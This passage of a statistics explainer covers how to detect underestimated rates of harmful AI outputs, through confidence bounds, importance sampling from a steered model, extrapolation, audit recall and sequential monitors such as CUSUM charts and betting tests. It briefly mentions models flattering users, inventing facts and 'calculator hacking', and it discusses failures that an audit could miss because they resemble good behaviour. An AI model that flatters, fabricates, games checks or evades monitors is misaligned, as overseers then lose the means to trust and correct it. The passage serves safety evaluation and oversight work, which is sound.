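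A developer whose prediction came from an ordinary test suite can do much the same without a full simulation by running a random sample of real requests through the test set-up. If the failure rate there matches the rate in real use, the test prompts were unrepresentative. If it matches the original prediction, the problem is in the set-up or the grader.

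## Drawing conclusions from few failures or none

Suppose a developer predicts that an assistant will give dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 replies, and reviewers find no such advice in the first 10,000 replies after release. If the prediction is right, the chance of finding none is about 90%. If the true rate is ten times the prediction, the chance is still about 37%. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is 0 in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which rate is correct.

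### The rule of three

A clean record can still rule out some failure rates. If failures are independent and each exposure has probability *p* of failing, the probability of no failures in *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 10,000 replies with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the predicted rate. A few failures raise the bound as follows.

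| Failures found | 95% upper bound | After 10,000 replies, per 100,000 | After 300,000 replies, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78 | 2.6 |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, so for zero failures that limit is 3.7/*n*.

The developer needs 300,000 replies without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. Even if the predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 were exactly right, this would happen only 5% of the time, because 300,000 replies would produce three failures on average. A more realistic aim is to show that the true rate is less than twice the prediction. If the prediction is right, about a million replies give a 79% chance of showing that.

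The bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the clean record, and the likely rate may be far lower. The bound also covers only failures the grader would have caught. If the grader catches 60% of failures, the bound on all failures rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

Safety benchmarks often use very small samples of each prompt. According to Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, they typically collect one to three answers per prompt. Three safe answers leave an upper bound of 63% on the probability that the next answer to that prompt is unsafe. (The exact formula is necessary here, since 3/*n* would give 100%.)

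Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much testing only one answer per request can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

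Errors by the automatic judge could account for some of this rise. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate on that model was no more than about 2 in 100,000, but the rate could have been higher on the other models.

### How much data reveals an underestimate

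The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an underestimate of a given size. The table applies the one-sided count test, at a 5% significance level, to a prediction of 1 failure in 100,000 replies.

| True rate ÷ predicted rate | Expected failures | Replies needed | Failures that count as an excess | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 3,000,000 | 40 or more | 79% |
| 2 | 9 | 900,000 | 15 or more | 79% |
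| 3 | 2.6 | 260,000 | 6 or more | 79% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 110,000 | 4 or more | 80% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 35,000 | 2 or more | 86% |

In the last row, the prediction implies an average of 0.35 failures in 35,000 replies. If the prediction is right, two or more failures occur 4.9% of the time. If the true rate is ten times higher, the average is 3.5 failures, and two or more occur 86% of the time. In the second row, a true rate twice the predicted one produces 18 failures on average, and the developer needs at least 15 to conclude that the prediction was too low. The power varies from row to row because failures come in whole numbers.

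A doubled rate therefore takes about 26 times as much data to detect as a tenfold one. For an assistant that gives 10,000 replies a day, detecting a tenfold rate would take about four days, and detecting a doubled rate would take three months. The number of replies needed is inversely proportional to the predicted rate, so for a prediction of 1 in 1,000, a doubled rate would take 9,000 replies to detect.

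Even one failure can be statistically significant if it comes early enough. If a predicted failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is correct, there is a 4.9% chance of at least one failure in the first 5,000 replies. But the developer has to choose the number of replies beforehand, because stopping to run the test whenever a failure appears would produce many more false alarms.

#### Why correlated failures require more data

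These figures assume that failures are independent. If failures come in groups of three, 9 expected failures amount to only 3 expected incidents. Detecting a doubled rate takes 9 expected incidents, so the developer needs 2.7 million replies instead of 900,000.

Survey statisticians use a general correction for data that come in equal-sized clusters:

effective exposures = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

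Here *m* is the number of exposures in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. With five turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, 100,000 turns carry as much information as about 71,000 independent ones. If all the turns in a conversation failed or succeeded together, the 100,000 turns would be equivalent to 20,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after observing no failures would then be 15 per 100,000, compared with 3 per 100,000 if all the turns were independent.

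Repeated test prompts have the same problem. To imitate an ordinary benchmark, Broadwater collected three answers to each of about 90 prompts at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The three answers to a prompt should be nearly identical, so the test has closer to 90 independent trials than 270. If all the answers were safe, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3.3% rather than 1.1%. Broadwater treats answers as independent for convenience and warns that shared causes, such as temporary server conditions, can make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

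Sampling one prompt thousands of times doesn't solve this, because a slightly different prompt can carry a very different risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling of 100 of the requests, with 100 answers per prompt, supported the general pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

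Failures can also cluster in time. If a faulty software update causes most failures and such updates happen twice a year, two weeks without a failure are weak evidence of a low failure rate, even if they include millions of replies.

### Combining a prediction with a small count

When there are only a few failures, the developer may not want to rely on the count alone. Bayesian updating combines it with what the developer believed beforehand, called the *prior*. For a rare failure rate, the usual prior is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a* ÷ *b*, and it carries as much weight as having already seen *a* failures in *b* exposures. After *O* failures in *n* new exposures, the updated distribution is also a gamma, and its mean is:

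updated rate = (*a* + *O*) ÷ (*b* + *n*)

Suppose two developers both start from a mean predicted failure rate of 1 in 100,000 replies, but one is much more confident than the other. The first 100,000 replies then contain 4 failures.

| | Confident prior | Weak prior |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 10, 1,000,000 | 0.5, 50,000 |
| Updated *a*, *b* | 14, 1,100,000 | 4.5, 150,000 |
| Updated rate per 100,000 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
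| 95% interval per 100,000 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 0.9 to 6.3 |
| Probability that the rate is more than twice the prediction | 3% | 74% |

The confident developer sees four times as many failures as predicted and barely changes the estimate. If failures continue at 4 per 100,000, the confident estimate will be 2.5 per 100,000 after a million replies, while the weak one will be 3.9. The confident estimate will take about 6.5 million replies to come within 10% of the observed rate, compared with about 325,000 for the weak one. Meanwhile, the developer will keep publishing an underestimate that appears to account for the evidence.

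The confident prior would be reasonable if the developer had seen 10 failures in a million comparable replies. But the 10 failures often come from a test or simulation, which may have a different failure rate from real use. In that case, the developer should choose *a* based on how accurate past forecasts were, not on the size of the test. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were typically off by a factor of 1.75. If such errors are equally likely in either direction and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they correspond to an *a* of about 2.5. With *b* set to 250,000 to keep the same mean, the updated rate in the example is 1.9 per 100,000. Even this prior may be too confident, because one of OpenAI's 20 forecasts was off by a factor of about 21.

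A prior can't supply information that the data lack. Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which is nearly the same as a gamma prior with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, to convert OpenAI's test scores for extremism into a predicted rate, even though the test suite had found no such failures in any earlier model. They predicted 0.1 failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 4.6.

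### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a failure occurs once in a billion uses, a random sample of practical size will almost certainly contain no examples of it. Wu and Hilton (2024) stated the general problem of estimating such probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and compared two methods. One samples more heavily from the inputs likely to cause the failure, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal workings. Later researchers have applied the first method to larger models and added a third, which extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small sample.

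#### Oversampling risky cases and reweighting

*Importance sampling* oversamples risky cases and reweights the results, as the audit of unflagged outputs does, but here the developer is choosing which cases to run rather than which outputs to review. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of it for finding rarer failures in deployment simulations.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is about medication doses, and the assistant fails in 1 in 1,000 of those. These failures then occur in one in a million conversations overall. A developer who simulates 10,000 medication conversations should find about ten failures, and can multiply the failure rate in the simulations by the topic's 0.1% share of conversations to get the overall rate. A random sample would need about 10 million conversations to contain as many of these failures.

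Oversampling leaves the failure rate of the other 99.9% of conversations poorly measured. If they also fail once in a million, a sample of 10,000 of them will almost certainly contain no failures, and the overall estimate will be half the true rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on their failure rate, which is 300 times the overall estimate. Oversampling therefore gives a much better estimate of known risks but hardly lowers the upper bound on the total failure rate.

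Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers to a single query. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it refuses less often. They draw *k* answers from the unsafe version and calculate:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version), summing over the harmful answers

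If 100 of 500 answers are harmful and those 100 have an average weight of 1/2,000, the estimated failure rate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer drew 500 answers from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none was harmful.

A more strongly altered model fails more often but also differs more from the real one, which makes the weights erratic. The researchers therefore blended the two models and switched back to the real model after the first part of each answer. They used 10% of the queries to choose the best settings. On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to leading questions. Across these tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match direct sampling, and it helped more when failures were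 rarer.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. A direct count of one failure in 10,000 answers has a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so it can't confirm a precise estimate. The comparison also left out queries for which the direct count was zero. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct counting.

Like a small random sample, importance sampling can be right on average but too low most of the time. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The unsafe version produces the first kind often but the second no more often than the real model does. About 97.5% of samples of 500 answers will contain none of the second kind and give an estimate of roughly half the true failure rate. The other 2.5% will give an estimate about 20 times too high. A developer can partly guard against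 this by checking whether one or two answers account for most of the estimate, and by repeating the calculation with an unsafe version built differently. Neither check will help if both unsafe versions miss the same kind of failure.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They list the automatic judge's errors as another limitation.

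#### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how risk grows as a model receives more queries. They measure the probability that each query in a small sample produces an unwanted behavior, then use the ten riskiest to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

The extrapolation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, if *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only 1 in *n* queries exceeds, then for large *n*:

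−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

The researchers find the constants *C* and *k* by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest queries. Suppose 1 query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the behavior, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The size of the exponent then shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest of the first 1,000.

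The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the figure was 86% for those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

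The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from an alternative that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries, instead of a line to the riskiest ten, were too low 72% of the time. This suggests that typical queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. In a separate test of which model would be better at finding dangerous queries, Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

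The risk of the worst query differs from an overall failure rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability that at least one of *n* replies would fail, which is more closely related to the expected number of failures. That probability can be high even if no single query is very risky. With samples of 1,000 queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

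Extrapolation will underestimate failure rates if the sample lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, but attackers look for new queries and users find new tasks. Ten queries are also very few for fitting a line, and the researchers tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

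Angell and colleagues used a simpler forecast on their reworded requests. They measured the risk of 30% of the rewordings and successfully predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a rewording above a given risk. The split was random, so most of the second group had close paraphrases in the first, which made the test easier than predicting the risk of new topics. The forecast also gives zero probability to any query riskier than the worst one measured, so it will underestimate the risk for much larger numbers of queries.

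#### Using output probabilities and model internals

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so a developer can find the probability of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to write it. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut in most of their experiments. It gives only a lower bound on the probability of the harmful behavior, because it leaves out other wordings of the same content. If the model could express that content in a thousand equally likely ways, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a thousand.

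Wu and Hilton tried to estimate failure rates without relying on examples of failures. They used three very small language models and defined the rare event as the model choosing a particular next word, with a true probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

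Their main method based on internals records the model's activations just before it chooses a word. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target word. The method works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. For example, if two internal conditions each occur 1 time in 1,000 and together cause a failure, independence implies a failure rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000 if they always occur together.

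In these experiments, importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by methods that use the model's internals, and then random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in internals because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the failure. If it finds none, it estimates the failure rate as zero, even when the true rate is higher.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave the rarest events a probability of zero, while the method based on model internals tended to overestimate their probability. They also note that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice.

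Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, if five steps each have a 1-in-10 chance given the one before, the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The method estimates each step's probability by exploring activations similar to those seen in normal use. It was less biased than the earlier method based on internals, but which method was better depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates. The score that Wu and Hilton used gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, so the method that overestimates can do better on it. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that lets the user set this imbalance and stays finite when an estimate is zero. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance might prefer the method that overestimates, but should expect an O/E below 1.

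### Failure types that nobody has seen

All these methods require someone to describe the failure first. The detection limit in OpenAI's preregistration for GPT-5.4 shows how to bound types that nobody has described. If an audit notices any new type that appears at least *m* times in *N* sampled turns, and there are at most *M* new types, the detectable rate *θ* is the lowest rate that satisfies:

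P(Binomial(*N*, *θ*) < *m*) ≤ *α* ÷ *M*

Here *α* is the accepted risk of missing at least one of the types. OpenAI's limit of 2.86 per 100,000 comes from *m* = 10, *M* = 10, *α* = 0.05 and about 700,000 turns. This limit depends heavily on how many examples the audit needs.

| Occurrences needed to notice a type | Detectable rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.86 |
| 50 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

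The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new types, but this rules out types above the limit only if the audit never misses a type with ten or more occurrences. The only evidence for such perfect recall is that the audit detected calculator hacking retrospectively. One success in one attempt is compatible with a recall as low as 5%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Even slightly imperfect recall would matter. If the audit had a 95% chance of noticing each type with ten or more occurrences, and ten new types occurred exactly at the detectable rate, it would miss at least one about 43% of the time, compared with the intended limit of 5%.

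The assumption may still be reasonable for failures that the audit can recognise. Suppose a type of failure occurs at the detectable rate, so that the sample contains about 20 examples, and the audit needs to catch only one. If its chances of catching each were independent, a chance of about 27% per example would be enough to keep the risk within OpenAI's limit. The greater danger is a failure that always looks like good behavior to the audit, because the audit could miss every example however large the sample.

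An operator can test an audit's recall by inventing failure types and planting ten examples of each in the sample, without telling the people or programs doing the audit. If 59 types are planted and the audit finds them all, the operator can be 95% confident that recall is at least 95% for failures of that sort. Real failures that nobody anticipated may be harder to spot than invented ones.

The limit also applies to each type separately. A hundred unknown types that each occurred once in 100,000 turns would all be below it, but together they would produce 100 failures per 100,000 turns, more than the 63.4 that OpenAI observed for harassment. The Good–Turing method roughly estimates the share of failures that belong to unseen types by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures seen. If reviewers sort 200 randomly sampled failures into types and 12 types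 have only one example, about 6% of all failures probably belong to unseen types.

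## Monitoring continuously without accumulating false alarms

The tests described so far have the stated false-alarm rate only if the developer runs them once, on a number of uses fixed in advance. Most operators test repeatedly, and each test is another chance to wrongly conclude that a correct prediction is too low. In Ebrahim's simulation of a risk model whose predictions were correct, testing ten times at the 5% level and acting on the first significant result raised the false-alarm rate to 21%.

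Ten tests on separate data would have given a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Ebrahim's rate was lower because each test reused all the earlier patients, so the results overlapped. But the rate still rises toward 100% as testing continues. Even when a prediction is correct, the gap between observed and expected failures, measured in standard deviations, fluctuates, and given enough time it will cross any fixed threshold, including the one for a p-value of 0.05.

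In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated yes-or-no outcomes that were "yes" 60% of the time. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit that should be wrong 10% of the time, and at any single sample size it was wrong that often. But when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

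If the operator can fix the number of looks in advance, the simplest remedy is to divide the significance level among them. Ten looks at 0.5% each brought Ebrahim's false-alarm rate down to 3.0%. However, each look then needs stronger evidence. With 10 failures expected after 10,000 uses, the threshold for an excess is 16 failures in a single test at the 5% level but 20 at the 0.5% level, so the 18 failures in the opening example would no longer be enough.

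An operator with no end date can allow each look a smaller chance of a false alarm than the last, so that the chances still add up to 5%. In one such scheme, the first look gets 3.0% and the tenth gets 0.03%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that limits corrected this way were wider than limits designed for continuous monitoring, because the correction ignores the overlap between looks.

### Two kinds of guarantee

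Monitors designed for continuous use limit false alarms in one of two ways. Some guarantee a long *average run length*, the average number of exposures before an alarm when nothing is wrong. Others cap the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5%.

A monitor designed to a target average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and the operator accepts these alarms as a routine part of running it. The time to a false alarm also varies widely around the average. If a monitor has a 1 in 200 chance of a false alarm at each step, its average run length is 200 steps, but half of the false alarms come within 138 steps and a tenth within 21.

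If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is capped at 5%, an operator whose prediction is right has at least a 95% chance of never seeing an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm is therefore strong evidence that the prediction is wrong, but it can take much longer to arrive if the failure rate rises late in the monitoring.

Podkopaev and Ramdas convert the second kind of monitor into the first, using a result that Lorden published in 1971. The operator starts a new test at every exposure, each with a probability *δ* of ever raising a false alarm, and acts when any of them signals. The average run length, meaning the average number of exposures before a false alarm, is then at least 1/*δ*. At *δ* = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 exposures, which is far too few for an assistant used thousands of times a day. To guarantee an average of a million exposures, each test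 needs a *δ* of one in a million.

### CUSUM charts

The best-known monitor with an average-run-length guarantee is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running score *U* that rises when measurements *X* are above their normal average *μ*₀:

new *U* = max(0, old *U* + *X* − *μ*₀ − *K*)

The allowance *K* is half the smallest increase that the operator wants to detect quickly. The chart signals when *U* passes a limit. Because *U* can't fall below 0, a long good record doesn't hide a later deterioration.

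Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted the chart to surgery, where patients have very different chances of dying. The risk-adjusted chart scores each outcome against that patient's predicted risk *p*. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcome is if the odds of failure are *δ* times the predicted odds with how probable it is if the prediction is right:

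score for a failure = log[*δ* ÷ (*δp* + 1 − *p*)]

score for a success = log[1 ÷ (*δp* + 1 − *p*)]

With *δ* = 2, the chart tests for a doubling of the odds, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the rate when failures are rare.

| Predicted failure probability | Score for a failure | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.692 | −0.001 |
| 1% | +0.683 | −0.010 |
| 20% | +0.511 | −0.182 |

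A failure on a risky task adds less to the running total than a failure on a safe one because it is less surprising, while a success on a risky task subtracts much more than a success on a safe one.

Suppose an assistant with a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has exactly 100 failures in its first 100,000 uses. The rate then doubles, and the next 10,000 uses produce 20 failures. The total is now 120 failures against a predicted 110, an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 1.09, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Over those last 10,000 uses, however, the CUSUM score rises by at least 3.9, because the earlier uses do not offset the new failures.

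Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, note that the risk-adjusted CUSUM chart shares the original CUSUM's optimality in signalling early after a change. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, found in simulations that it performed much better than the variable life adjusted display, a case-by-case chart that hospitals commonly use. They also warn that adding up outcomes over a long period before assessing them can delay the discovery of a problem.

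#### The calibration CUSUM

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, generalise the surgical chart to any system that outputs probabilities. Their version accepts several cases at each time point and can look for a second kind of error, in which predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. It replaces each predicted probability *p* with an adjusted one:

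*g*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* ÷ [*δp*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*]

Here *δ* shifts the odds up or down and *γ* stretches or compresses them. The score at each time point is the log-likelihood of the outcomes under the adjusted probabilities minus their log-likelihood under the original ones. Setting *γ* to 1 gives the formulas above. To detect underestimated failure rates, an operator needs the "shift up" chart, with *δ* = 2 and *γ* = 1, which tests whether events are more frequent than the model predicted.

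The limit has to allow for the mix of cases, because the score moves differently when tasks are risky than when they are safe. Franck and colleagues recalculate it by simulation at each time point:

1. Generate thousands of sets of outcomes for the current cases, assuming that the predicted probabilities are right.
2. Update a simulated chart with each set.
3. Set the limit so that a chosen share *α* of the simulated charts are above it.
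4. Discard the charts above the limit, and draw replacements from the rest before the next time point.

This keeps the chance of a false alarm close to *α* at every step, so the average run length should be about 1/*α*.

In the simulations, *α* was 0.005, for a target average of 200 time points before a false alarm. When the predictions were right, the average was between 205 and 234, depending on the settings. When the real odds were twice the predicted odds, the shift-up chart signalled after an average of 37 time points with one case per time point, and after 20 with three.

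The test conditions favoured the chart in two ways. Franck and colleagues always set it to detect exactly the error they had introduced, and they used one fixed list of predictions for each setting. The single list may explain why the chart, oddly, took longer to signal a doubling of the odds with an average of four cases per time point (23 time points) than with three.

The simulated predictions were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half the cases were events. Rare failures take far longer to detect. For a predicted rate of 1 in 1,000, a chart with a fixed limit of 3.0 detects a doubled rate after about 5,900 uses, or 12 failures, and raises a false alarm about once in 68,000 uses. Raising the limit to 5.5 reduces false alarms to about one in a million uses but delays detection to about 12,000 uses.

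#### The image-classification test

Franck and colleagues also tried the chart on an image classifier that estimates the probability that a picture shows a vehicle rather than an animal. The classifier's raw scores were much too close to 0 and 1, so the researchers first recalibrated them on 2,500 images. They then ran the chart on 7,500 more images that resembled the training data, and it did not signal.

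A second trial used a classifier trained and recalibrated without any pictures of birds or planes. The chart gave no signal during the first 3,500 monitored images, which contained neither. From image 3,501 on, half the images showed birds or planes, and the chart signalled at image 3,533.

That is fast, but the change was abrupt and large. Franck and colleagues point out that new kinds of object would usually appear now and then, which would slow detection. The limit may also have been imprecise, because they set *α* to 1 in 100,000 and used 100,000 simulated charts, so only about one simulated chart was above the limit at each step.

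Detection also depended on the choice of chart. Franck and colleagues ran four charts on the same images. The main chart, designed to detect predictions that were too extreme, signalled, as did the shift-up chart. The charts for events less frequent than predicted and for predictions not extreme enough did not. An operator who doesn't know what kind of error to expect can run several charts at once, but their false alarms add up.

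### A betting test

A different kind of monitor bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the developer's prediction. If the prediction is right, the bets are fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so a large fortune is evidence that the prediction is wrong.

Suppose the predicted failure rate is 0.001 and the gambler bets that it is really 0.002. After each use, the gambler's money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the outcome:

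after a failure: 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2

after a success: 0.998 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.999

The operator concludes that the prediction was too low when $1 has grown to $20. Statisticians call each multiplier an *e-value* and the running product an *e-process*.

If the true rate is 0.002, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average by:

0.002 × log 2 + 0.998 × log(0.998 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.000387 per use

The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so reaching it takes roughly 7,700 uses and 15 failures. The exact average is slightly higher, about 8,400 uses and 17 failures, because the last failure usually carries the total past 20. A fixed-sample test needs 9,000 uses for a 79% chance of detecting the same doubling. The betting test is quicker on average and will eventually detect the doubling, but an unlucky run can take much longer.

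After the 18 failures in 10,000 uses from the opening example, the gambler has about 12 dollars. This is not yet enough to raise an alarm, although the fixed-sample test gave a p-value of 0.014. Dividing 1 by the gambler's money gives a cautious p-value, here 0.08, that remains valid however often the operator has checked the results. Another failure within about the next 170 uses would be enough to raise the alarm.

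#### Why the bound holds at every stopping time

If the prediction is right, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998 ÷ 0.999) = 0.002 + 0.998 = 1

The gambler's expected wealth is therefore one dollar after any number of uses. No rule for when to stop can change this, because each bet is fair whatever happened before it.

Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching at least 20 dollars. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 1 in 20, the gambler's expected money would be more than 20 × 1/20, or one dollar, which is impossible when every bet is fair and the money can't go below zero. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. In this example the actual probability is about 4%, again because the total usually passes 20 instead of landing on it.

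The same argument holds if the operator stops early, continues past the planned end, or checks after every use. It also holds if the true rate is below 0.001, because the bets are then unfavourable to the gambler. It requires only that the chance of the next failure, given everything so far, is no higher than predicted. Clustered failures violate that condition, and three copies of one bad answer multiply the gambler's money by eight. As with the fixed-sample test, the remedy is to count by user or conversation and place one bet on each.

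#### Choosing the alternative

The bound holds for any alternative rate the gambler bets on, but the choice affects how quickly the bet detects an underestimate. If the true rate is 0.005, the bet on 0.002 reaches 20 after about 1,300 uses. If the true rate is below about 0.00144, the gambler's money tends to shrink over time and may never reach 20. A true rate of 0.0013 could therefore go undetected, even though it is 30% above the prediction.

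An operator who doesn't know how large the error might be can split the dollar among several bets, such as one-third each on 0.00125, 0.002 and 0.005, and add up the proceeds. The average of several fair bets is also fair. The operator may also adjust the bets based on past outcomes, as long as each bet is in place before its outcome is known. To ignore failure rates up to 1.25 times the original prediction, the operator can use 0.00125 as the predicted rate and bet on a higher rate.

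If the system gives each task its own probability, the multiplier is calculated from that probability, as in the risk-adjusted CUSUM. The CUSUM score is the logarithm of the gambler's money, except that the gambler starts over with a new dollar whenever the total falls below one. Because of these restarts, a CUSUM can't bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

#### When the failure rate rises late

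The free dollars help if the system starts well and deteriorates later. After 100,000 uses at the predicted failure rate, a gambler who began with one dollar and received no more typically has less than a trillionth of a dollar left. If the failure rate then doubles, the gambler has to win back the lost money before reaching 20 dollars.

A compromise is to start a new bet each month, staking 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] dollars on the bet that starts in month *k*. The stakes add up to at most one dollar however long the monitoring lasts, so the 5% bound still holds. The table assumes 10,000 uses a month and a failure rate that doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 after ten months.

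| Monitor | False alarms | Average uses needed to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 88,000 |
| A new bet each month | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 21,000 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5.5 | About one per million uses | At most about 12,000 |

Monthly bets delay the alarm only a little if the prediction was wrong from the beginning. The first month's stake is half a dollar, which has to grow fortyfold to raise the alarm, so detection takes about 10,000 uses instead of 8,400.

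#### Outcomes that arrive late

An operator who learns of failures before confirming successes should wait until a case's follow-up period has ended before entering its outcome, even if the case has already failed. If each failure counts as soon as someone reports it but each success counts only after three weeks without a complaint, the gambler's money will grow even when the prediction is right.

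Delay causes another problem when the outcomes of nearby cases may be related. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, split forecasts whose outcomes arrive *h* steps later into *h* interleaved sequences, bet on each separately and average the results. The average no longer behaves like a fair gamble at every moment, so the operator needs a higher alarm threshold. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives it as 2.718 × log(*h*) ÷ *α*. For daily forecasts with a seven-day wait and *α* = 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to about 106.

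### PITMonitor and changes in calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies the betting idea to a different question, whether the relationship between predictions and outcomes has changed. Farran's program, PITMonitor, uses the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability the model gave to a result no higher than the one that occurred. If a model gives a 70% chance that a task will take 12 minutes or less, and the task takes exactly 12 minutes, the PIT is 0.7. When the predicted distributions are right, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

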